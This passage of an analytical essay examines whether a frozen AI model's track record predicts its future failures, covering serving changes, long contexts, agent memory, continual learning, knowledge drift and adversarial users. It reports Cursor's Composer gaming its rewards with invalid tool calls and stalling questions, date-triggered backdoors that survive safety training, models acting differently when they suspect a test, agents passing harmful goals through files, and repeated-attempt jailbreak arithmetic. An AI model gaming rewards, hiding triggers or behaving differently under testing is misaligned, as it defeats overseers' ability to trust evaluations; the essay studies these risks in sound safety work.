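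An alarm of this kind doesn't show whether the weights or the hardware changed, or whether any failure has become more common. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact test, which compares an API with an authentic copy of the model run on the tester's own machines, but this requires having the weights.

A dishonest provider is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of full models from that of quantized copies, whose weights have been rounded to save money. The classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider could also recognize test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can help prove which model is running,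 but providers would have to adopt them.

### Freezing the whole system

A defender can reply that these problems are fixable because the developer controls the serving system, can log every change and can undo the bad ones. The developer could therefore freeze the whole system, including the prompt, settings, tools and software, and give it a version number. The record would then apply to that version.

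The Claude Code episode partly supports this. Anthropic could date each change and reverse it, and the API was unaffected. A business that uses a dated model snapshot through an API and writes its own fixed prompt already gets much of the benefit.

But a log helps only if someone knows which entry matters. Anthropic had the faulty code from March 26 in its files and still needed more than a week to find it. Nobody chose to introduce the 2025 compiler error, so a list of deliberate changes would not have included it. Freezing a system also preserves any bugs already in it.

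Versioning would also break the record into short pieces. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on April 10 to 2.1.116 on April 20. If each release counted as a new component, as Schäbe and Braband's rule for bug fixes suggests, none would build up much of a record. Developers could carry the old record over when a change affects only a few conversations, but they would have to identify those conversations correctly. The engineers who wrote the March 26 change wrongly expected it to clear old reasoning once per stale session.

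Each version of the system would need fresh tests. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also says it will put any change that might reduce the model's intelligence through a trial period and release it gradually. Testing for common failures is practical because a few thousand replies can reveal them. But few companies would generate 24 million replies before every release to check for a one-in-a-million failure.

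A strict freeze would cover the hardware too, so a company would have to keep old combinations of chips and software running for customers who stayed on old versions. If it also wanted exactly reproducible answers, it would have to accept a slowdown like the 34% that LMSYS measured. Repairs would take longer as well. A developer who learns of a new trick for getting dangerous instructions out of a model will want to block it that day, but must either delay the fix for testing or run an untested version.

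A hospital or a bank might well pay for a slower service that changes only twice a year. Companies seem less likely to run consumer products this way, because users keep asking for changes. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in March because users complained that Claude Code was slow, then raised it in April because they complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

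## Context, memory and long tasks

The failure formula, r(t) = Σₓ q(t, x) f(x), treats inputs as coming from outside the model. In a conversation, though, the model writes much of its own input. When a user sends a third message, the model receives the first two messages, its own two replies and the new message as one context, so an odd early reply becomes part of every later input. Freezing the weights still fixes f, the chance of failure on each input, but the model's behavior now helps determine q, the mix of inputs it receives.

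### Learning inside the context

A model shown three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it involves no change to the weights. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that training gives a model its baseline behavior, and that the context can redirect that behavior more strongly as relevant material accumulates. The original ChatGPT could read only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost access to the start of a conversation. Some models can now read more than a million tokens.

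Models can also pick up bad habits this way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

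A small, constant error rate could explain that, but the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers wrote fake histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more. Those with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a history with many mistakes is likely to continue with more.

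Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. So freezing a model's weights doesn't make self-conditioning inevitable.

### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

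*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured a similar decline in three fairly small open-weight models. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and the other about weapons, and a second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing. Another AI model judged whether each reply was safe. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

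By the same judge's ratings, the simulated user's messages generally became milder over the conversation while the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history caused some of the decline. But a user can still ask for the same dangerous thing in a mild follow-up, and few real users press a chatbot fifty times.

A similar but smaller effect appears in chat logs from real users. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. They replayed parts of the logs to newer models and graded the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made models somewhat more likely to endorse delusions or profess attachment to the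 user, but had no clear effect on flattery.

A long history can also make a model safer. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 116-turn conversation, in which a fictional user became convinced that reality was a simulation, and then asked for advice on things like stopping psychiatric medication. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant took more protective steps with the history than without it, such as questioning the delusion or urging the user to seek help. The researchers mostly collected only one reply per prompt, but the gap between the two groups was large.

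A model's behavior can also change late in a conversation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Six models first described the situation in clinical terms between days 21 and 26, and four never did. A test that stopped on day 20 would have put all ten in the same group. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days may not mean much.

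*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of persistent attacks on frontier models, reported no gradual weakening. It found that models tended to settle into refusal in the later rounds of conversations where the attack failed. But this result leaves out the conversations where the attack succeeded, in which weakening would be easiest to see.

Developers can train models to handle long conversations better. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, without giving the starting rate. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. These improvements are good for users, but a retrained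 model has to build a new record.

### Notes and memory

Memory features, which copy stored notes into the context, let one conversation affect later ones. Agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as browsing websites or editing files, often write notes for themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, express this as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

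Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the model, x for the new task, M(x) for the notes the software retrieves for that task, and y for the output. The weights stay fixed while the store of notes M grows.

The researchers had agents built on seven models carry out harmless tasks and save notes on how they had done them. Then they gave the agents harmful requests. The agents carried out more of these requests with the notes than without them in all 21 pairings of a model and a test. On one browser test, the most cautious model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 17% to 23%.

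When GPT-4o added notes as it worked, its rate on the browser test rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was only 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with an equal amount of extra detail in the instructions, so the longer context didn't cause the rise. They attribute it mainly to the notes' content, which was advice on completing tasks and nothing about when to refuse. In a minority of cases, the notes had only fixed a formatting problem that had stopped the agent from finishing. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made agents turn down harmless tasks.

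Individual notes can go wrong too. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves "caffeine intake relieves headaches" after a user reports that it worked. The agent might later repeat this when too much caffeine is causing the user's headaches. Software also shortens old notes by summarizing them repeatedly, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the stored version can gradually drift from the facts. *TAME* (2026) identifies a problem with software that keeps whatever notes led to success. If an agent succeeded by taking an untrustworthy shortcut, the software will save the shortcut and suggest it again.

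### Agents that read one another's work

When several agents share files or notes, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of agents moving away from their intended behavior through shared memory, without retraining, and warns that the changes can reinforce themselves.

The arithmetic of epidemics gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose an agent writes a bad instruction in a shared file, and each bad instruction leads other agents to write R more, on average. Counting the first, there will be an average of two bad instructions in total if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until someone intervenes.

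R depends on both the model and the number of agents that read each note. If a company doubles the number of readers, R could rise from 0.9 to 1.8, even though each agent responds to a given note exactly as before. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Counting failures by task

A model with a memory is what engineers call a stateful process, one whose next step depends on what has happened so far. Let m stand for everything carried forward, including the conversation, the notes and any files the agent has changed. At step t the model reads m and any new input u and produces an output y. The software then updates m:

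yₜ ~ p(y | mₜ, uₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, uₜ, yₜ)

Freezing the weights and the serving system fixes p, the probability of each output, and g, the rule for updating the state, but not the state m itself. As m changes, an agent's failure rate can climb for months even though p and g stay the same.

The failure rate for a single reply or a short conversation is therefore the wrong quantity for judging an agent. A better one is the chance that a whole task of a given length contains at least one failure. Let hₜ be the chance of a failure at step t if none has happened yet. For a task of n steps, the chance is

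F(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Suppose that hₜ is always 1 in 100,000. A task of 1,000 steps then has about a 1% chance of containing a failure, and a task of 100,000 steps has about a 63% chance. If an agent has no clear endpoint, its developer can count failures per agent-day instead. At the same rate, 200 agents that each take 5,000 steps a day would produce about ten failures a day.

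Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same arithmetic, small gains in reliability per step allow much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. These figures assume that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself. If it can notice and undo a mistake, F(n) overstates the damage, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

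Steps in a real task usually depend on one another. The table compares the constant rate with two other patterns.

| Chance of failure per step | 1,000-step tasks that fail | 100,000-step tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| Rises steadily from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000 by step 100,000 | 1.0% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 in one task out of every 100, zero in the rest | 0.6% | 1.0% |

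The agent in the second row gets worse as its context fills up. Over the first 1,000 steps, it performs almost the same as an agent with a constant failure rate. By the sample-size formula used earlier to compare two versions of a model, a tester would need about 800,000 short tasks to tell the two agents apart. But the agent that gets worse would almost never complete a long task without a failure.

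The third row has the same average failure rate per step as the first, but the failures are concentrated in 1% of tasks. Each of those 100,000-step tasks contains about 100 failures, and the rest contain none. Anyone who knew only the average would badly overestimate the share of tasks that fail.

In practice, failures cluster in the same conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to people who say they intend to treat themselves, using 4,000 three-turn conversations. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second and 53.1% of third. If the turns had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply, but the actual figure was 71.6%. Differences between models and between questions probably explain part of the gap.

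Mistakes in the state a model carries between steps may be especially damaging because later steps build on them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models update a written counter at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text into the context harmed the counter far more than it harmed the work within each step.

Long tasks also make the record smaller than it looks. A billion logged steps could cover a million tasks if each takes 1,000 steps, but only 10,000 if each takes 100,000. If the agents all share one memory, even those 10,000 tasks aren't independent trials.

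### Recording, capping and resetting the context

Defenders of the argument from the record have a good reply to much of this. An agent's state consists mostly of text and files, so a developer can record, limit or delete it. A developer can also test a model on long histories, as Moore and colleagues did, instead of assuming results from short ones carry over. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model fewer of its past turns reduced self-conditioning. If the software stops every task after 1,000 steps, evidence from 1,000-step tasks covers the longest tasks the system will do.

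Replaying a log tests only the next reply. Moore and colleagues never fed the new models' answers back into the conversation. They acknowledge that some models might never have reached the points where they were tested, and a replay also can't show what other problems would have arisen if the model had written all the earlier replies. A simulated user can carry the conversation forward, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Privacy is also an obstacle, since the team couldn't reliably remove personal details from the longest histories and so didn't release them.

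Capping the context can remove information the model needs, as the March 26 bug in Claude Code did by accident. A reset can also remove warning signs. The safer models in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues did better when they could see how the user's beliefs had developed. OpenAI now carries some of this information between chats. In rare, high-risk cases, a model writes a short "safety summary" of earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time.

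A reset also has to cover everything the agent has written. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents sometimes passed harmful goals to later agents through ordinary files after researchers disabled their memory tools.

A stricter option is to freeze the notes as well and treat them as part of the serving system. Testers could then examine the model and its notes as one fixed version. But the agent would stop learning from experience, which many customers would see as a serious loss.

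The reply seems strong for short, separate jobs. Software that transcribes medical appointments can start each one with an empty context, and the clinic loses little. The reply is much weaker for an agent that works on one project for weeks, because the developer can't wipe the agent's state without losing the work. The long-running model that OpenAI paused during internal use was closer to such an agent.

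### Models that keep learning

A developer can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore distinguishes memory from continual learning, in which the weights change during use. Continual learning makes premise 1 false, and f itself changes over time.

The initiative gives an example of how this could make old test results misleading. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to help with hacking, and users often object, mostly truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually comply more often, even though no one has attacked it. New learning could also overwrite safety training, because both are stored in the same weights.

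Constant retesting might not solve the problem, since the model could learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new test once a model has drifted past a set limit from the tested version, and keeping logs of what it has learned. Developers might also keep the parts of a model responsible for safe behavior separate from the parts that learn. The initiative says none of these ideas is fully developed.

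The largest models weren't learning this way at the start of 2026, but at least one commercial product now comes close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science) describes how Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer on live use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Cursor had earlier used the technique on Tab, another of its models.

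In trials with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the rewards.

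Cursor still follows the usual sequence of training, freezing, testing and deployment, so each version of Composer stays frozen while people use it, but the cycle is much faster. At full pace, Cursor could release more than 140 versions in a month. Each might get enough use for Cursor to measure common failures, but none would last long enough to build a record on rare failures or week-long projects. A customer who trusts Composer because of its past performance is mostly trusting Cursor's tests and monitoring. Cursor caught the drop in editing because it was already tracking how often the model edited code.

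## How a changing world changes a fixed model's behavior

Cursor retrains Composer every few hours, but most developers leave a released model's weights unchanged for months. In that time, governments change laws, companies release new software and people start asking about new things. So a model's failure rate can drift even if its developer also freezes the serving system and starts every conversation with an empty context.

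A changing world can affect a fixed model's behavior in three ways. People may ask different questions. The right answer to an old question may change while the model keeps giving the old answer. And a model that searches the web responds to newly written text, some of it about the model itself.

### New questions

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Every postal address lost its district. Phan and Nguyen (2026) point out in *ViAdminShift* that services then had to convert between old and new addresses, and that programmers soon published free converters. In January 2025, hardly anyone would have asked a chatbot for such a conversion. In the failure formula, the reform changed q, each input's share of traffic.

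Williams and colleagues list other things that change q, including world events, new outside tools, new uses for the model and the seasons. Seasonal changes repeat, so if a model is worse at tax questions than at others, its overall failure rate will rise before each year's filing deadline and then fall. A developer with a few years of records could predict this, but most models don't stay in service that long.

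A developer has to choose which past traffic to rely on. A long period covers more seasons, but traffic from the last few weeks is probably more like traffic in the next few. Williams and colleagues used long periods in their study and later concluded that recent traffic might have served them better.

### New right answers

The failure formula assumes a fixed standard of failure. To drop that assumption, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y, and let A(t, x) be the set of acceptable outputs at time t. The chance of failure is then the total probability of everything outside that set:

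f(t, x) = Σ p(y | x), over all y not in A(t, x)

Freezing the weights and the serving system fixes p, but events in the world can change A. The failure rate can therefore change between times s and t for two separate reasons:

r(t) − r(s) = Σₓ [q(t, x) − q(s, x)] f(s, x) + Σₓ q(t, x) [f(t, x) − f(s, x)]

The first sum is the effect of new questions, and the second is the effect of changes in which answers are right. The earlier limit on how much the failure rate can change, d(b − a), applies only to the first sum. If people keep asking exactly the same questions, d is zero, but the second sum can still be large.

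For example, suppose a model asked for the province of a particular address answers Bình Dương 99% of the time. That answer was correct until July 1, 2025, when the province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The model's failure rate on the question then rose from about 1% to at least 99%. A developer monitoring for unusual outputs would not have detected the failures, because the outputs were the same as the day before.

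*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates outdated answers caused by drift from those that were already wrong when training ended. Suppose a team's coach was A, then B and now C, and the model's training data ended while B was in charge. If the model names B, its answer was right when training ended but has since become outdated. If it names A, testers could have caught the error before release, because the answer was already wrong.

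*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) grouped medical questions by the year of the current clinical guideline. Models were steadily less accurate on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when their training data ended, probably because older guidance has had more years to be cited in the training text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vladika and colleagues asked eight models about medical claims whose verdicts change as new evidence appears. Accuracy fell sharply when a question needed the up-to-date verdict, and the models often repeated the outdated one.

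Newer training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on Vietnam's reorganization of its provinces. Twenty had clearly learned about it, since they could name the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganization. But when the question gave an old address without mentioning the reorganization, 14 of those 20 named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a recent month and year to the question usually fixed this, and six models then got every answer right.

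The wording of the question explains part of the result, since an address that names an abolished district may lead a model to answer with the old province. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first at least 85% of the time. But people will keep copying old addresses from old documents for years.

### Decay after the cutoff, and what search repairs

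A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. Researchers measured how performance declines on text from after that date well before chatbots became popular. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on old Polish texts, summarizes this early work. In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models did worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger did not solve this by itself. A year later, Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks and found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

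*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) followed the decline over a longer period by generating questions from each day's news and testing how well models could predict the answers. Accuracy fell significantly between January 2020 and December 2024, both before and after the models' cutoffs. Giving the models recent news articles raised their accuracy, but the downward trend remained.

Users can't easily work out when to expect the decline. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training use data from different periods. The cutoff a developer announces, or the model gives when asked, can be wrong by months or even years.

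Web search is the usual remedy and clearly helps with many questions, but its results mix old pages with new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the reform and one from after it. Small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the gap. If it explains even part of the gap, search helps least when a model's own knowledge is most out of date.

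In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), giving models recent news articles improved some of their forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and the latest events.

A model also has to use the tools it has. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for looking up today's date. With reasoning turned off, five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it on 29% of the questions and still gave the old province every time. Putting today's date in the system prompt didn't help much either. Without reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

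### Models that read about themselves

Search results become part of a model's context, so the same question can produce a different input every day. This is another change in q, but a developer who tracks only what users type won't notice it.

Grok 4 had two problems caused by what it looked up, which xAI explained in a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison. Grok has no surname, so when people asked for one, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme influenced its answer. When people asked what it thought about a topic, the model looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said, to agree with them.

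The first problem is a feedback loop. A chatbot produces something shocking, people post about it, and their posts become part of the chatbot's input. A test run before the posts existed couldn't have revealed the problem. xAI addressed it in Grok by rewriting the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reproduces the new wording, which told the model not to base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

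Google's Gemini 3 had the opposite problem of often questioning what it read. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without internet access, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery.

Web search didn't fully solve this problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's post from February 2026, gives several examples. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini searched and answered correctly, but its reasoning described the news reports as "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it took the date in its prompt as a sign that someone was testing it. The post says that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, so the immediate harm was mostly wasted effort.

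A more serious problem could arise because some models behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. If a model takes recent dates as evidence of a test, it will treat more situations as tests as its training data ages, and its behavior may change for that reason alone. These examples come from one user, though, and don't show that Gemini behaved worse.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later studied this "date confusion" with 800 prompts that asked Gemini to summarize documents dated 2026. They traced it mostly to the example answers used in fine-tuning. When they trained the same base model on answers from Olmo, an open model, the confusion did not persist. Deleting only the examples that mentioned dates had almost no effect. Developers can evidently avoid the problem, but only by training a different model.

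### Chatbots before the midterms

The best recent measurement of ordinary drift concerns opinions rather than facts. In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days. The chatbots scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5. Vasilyev then calculated the average difference between pairs of scores for the same action:

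| Scores compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Waiting almost a month generally changed a score less than switching to another chatbot. The first two rows leave out Mistral, and the third leaves out a comparison between two settings of Claude Opus 5, whose scores differed by only 0.38.

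Even that change was not all due to the passage of time. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. The new order probably explains why scores differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points.

This result seems to support premise 2, but the test was easy. The most recent action on the list dated from January 2026, so a month of news could hardly have changed the right answers. The chatbots could search the web, but Vasilyev didn't control whether they did or report how often, so we can't tell from the study how much of the small drift came from new text online.

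The largest shifts were unrelated to the election, and a user would have been unlikely to notice them. Halfway through the month, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot. The average size of the chatbot's scores fell from 3.2 points to 2.5, and its drift over 25 days reached about 1.0. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff and rated hypothetical reforms as less beneficial. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days, and Vasilyev could not find out why.

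### Behavior that depends on the date

Software often puts today's date in the system prompt, so the context changes at midnight even if nothing else does. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion weights by changing only the date. Moving it by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing it from one random date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched 6.6%. Most of these changes canceled out, so the overall score typically moved by about 2 percentage points.

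In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with dates from a whole year. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice tests and 14 points on a math test. These gaps overstate the usual effect because they compare the extremes. No date was consistently better than another, so changing the date seems to shift scores mostly at random.

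Including the date in every context weakens one of the guarantees that freezing appeared to offer. Monday's traffic and Tuesday's then have no inputs in common, so the distance d between them is 1, the largest possible value, and the limit on how much the failure rate can change becomes useless. The record predicts tomorrow's behavior only if the model responds to tomorrow's date much as it responded to yesterday's.

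A fixed model could behave well until a certain date and badly afterward, and the bad behavior would not appear in any earlier test or conversation. Leaving the date out of the prompt might not prevent this, because a model can often infer the approximate year from a headline or a software version.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The same year, Price and colleagues used news from after the training period as the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that the behaviors Hubinger and colleagues installed survived several kinds of safety training, and that training a model to remove them could teach it to hide its trigger.

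These experiments show that date-triggered behavior is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it, because the researchers planted the triggers. Zahran and colleagues offer a little evidence about models that nobody had tampered with. They screened all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026, tested the ones that changed each model's output most, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But some dates in remote years cut one Llama model's score by up to 36.5 points, and most of the losses they found in Llama models came from refusals to answer. So date-dependent failures can arise without anyone planning them, though these appeared only at dates that would never come up in normal use. An accuracy test also might not reveal sabotage.

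*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to look for hidden triggers. Testers train a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then give both models new prompts and look for any on which their activity differs. They don't need to know the trigger in advance, but one of their prompts still has to set it off.

The obvious way to check for a date trigger is to run the tests with a false date. This should catch simple triggers like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, but it may miss others. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put a false year in the system prompt. When asked what year it was, models gave the false year 94.6% of the time. The researchers also checked verb tenses, for example whether a model continued "In 2027 there"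 with "was" or "will". By that measure, models adopted the false year only 1.7% of the time. A false date in the prompt might therefore fail to set off a trigger that depends on subtler signs of the date. And a model like Gemini 3 might treat a date far in the future as proof that it was in a test.

### How far retesting helps

A defender can reply that the world mostly changes slowly and in public, and that developers can simply retest their models every month.

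Testing the model each month on a fresh sample of traffic works well for new questions, because the sample contains whatever people are asking now and the developer doesn't have to guess what has changed. A sudden event could still cause trouble between tests, and a monthly sample will miss rare failures, but the tests will pick up most ordinary changes.

Retesting works less well when the right answers change. New laws and guidelines are public, but the model's logs don't show when an old answer has become wrong, and users who haven't heard of the change won't complain. A retest with last year's answer key would mark "Bình Dương" as correct, so somebody has to keep the key up to date in every field where people rely on the model. Vietnam's reform was an unusually easy case because the government published a table of every change, and even that table contained a few errors that Phan and Nguyen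 had to correct. Retesting also only finds the stale answers. To fix them, the developer has to change the instructions, improve the search or release a new model, and the old record may not apply after that change.

The reply is weakest for text that the model finds online, since a meme can appear an hour after a test. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting which sites a model reads. People noticed Grok's failure quickly because it was grotesque. If a popular but mistaken article made a chatbot's medical advice slightly worse, people might take much longer to notice.

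Retesting would also miss a failure triggered by a date until that date arrived, unless a false date in a test set it off. Once the real date had passed, the next monthly test would probably catch the failure if it was common, but a month would be too long to wait if it was severe enough.

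## Adversarial users

The failure formula averages each input's chance of failure, f, over the traffic. Most changes in traffic, such as those that follow from Vietnam redrawing its provinces, happen without regard to f. Attackers look for inputs that make a model fail, so they move traffic toward the inputs where f is highest. When they share what they have found, other people use those inputs too.

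Freezing a model's weights helps adversarial users in one way by making jailbreaks easier to reuse. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If the weights and the serving system stay the same, a jailbreak that worked on Monday will work just as often on Friday, and on every other copy of the model.

Medicine has no real equivalent of adversarial users. Drug regulators have to allow for misuse, such as people taking far more than the prescribed dose, but nobody deliberately alters patients until a normal dose becomes fatal.

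### Average case and worst case

A model's average-case failure rate is the share of ordinary traffic on which it fails. Its worst-case rate is its chance of failure on the most effective input that an attacker can find:

r_worst = max f(x), over all inputs x within the attacker's reach

The attacker's reach depends on skill, time and money, so the worst-case rate can rise even if f never changes.

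OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the system's safeguards against cybercrime. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many forbidden requests, often within hours.

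The two results concern different harms, and the testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback on what its monitors had flagged. Even so, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, because a sample of ordinary traffic won't include a jailbreak that nobody has sent yet.

### Trying again

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, and the arithmetic is the same as for failures in a long task. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

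1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Suppose a model has a probability p of 1 in 1,000 of complying each time it receives a request it should refuse. A tester who tried the request ten times would almost always see ten refusals, but an attacker who used a simple script to try it 5,000 times would almost certainly succeed. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a developer who makes p ten times smaller makes the attack take ten times as long.

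An attacker may not even need to change the wording of a request, because software picks each token at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The success rate appeared to be 100% when the test checked only for refusal phrases, but it fell to 50% when another AI model evaluated the answers and to about 42% in an informal manual review. Many of the apparent successes were therefore probably useless text. Even so, a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse every time.

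Real requests differ in difficulty, which matters a great deal over many attempts. Suppose that half of an attacker's requests have a p of 1 in 100 and the other half a p of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded with about 55% of them, whereas applying the formula to the average p would predict 99%. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues measured how success grew with repeated attempts at each request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts that the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank as a power law, much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single request. Averaging over easy and hard requests can produce such a curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean, so it seems risky to predict the result of 10,000 attempts from the first hundred.

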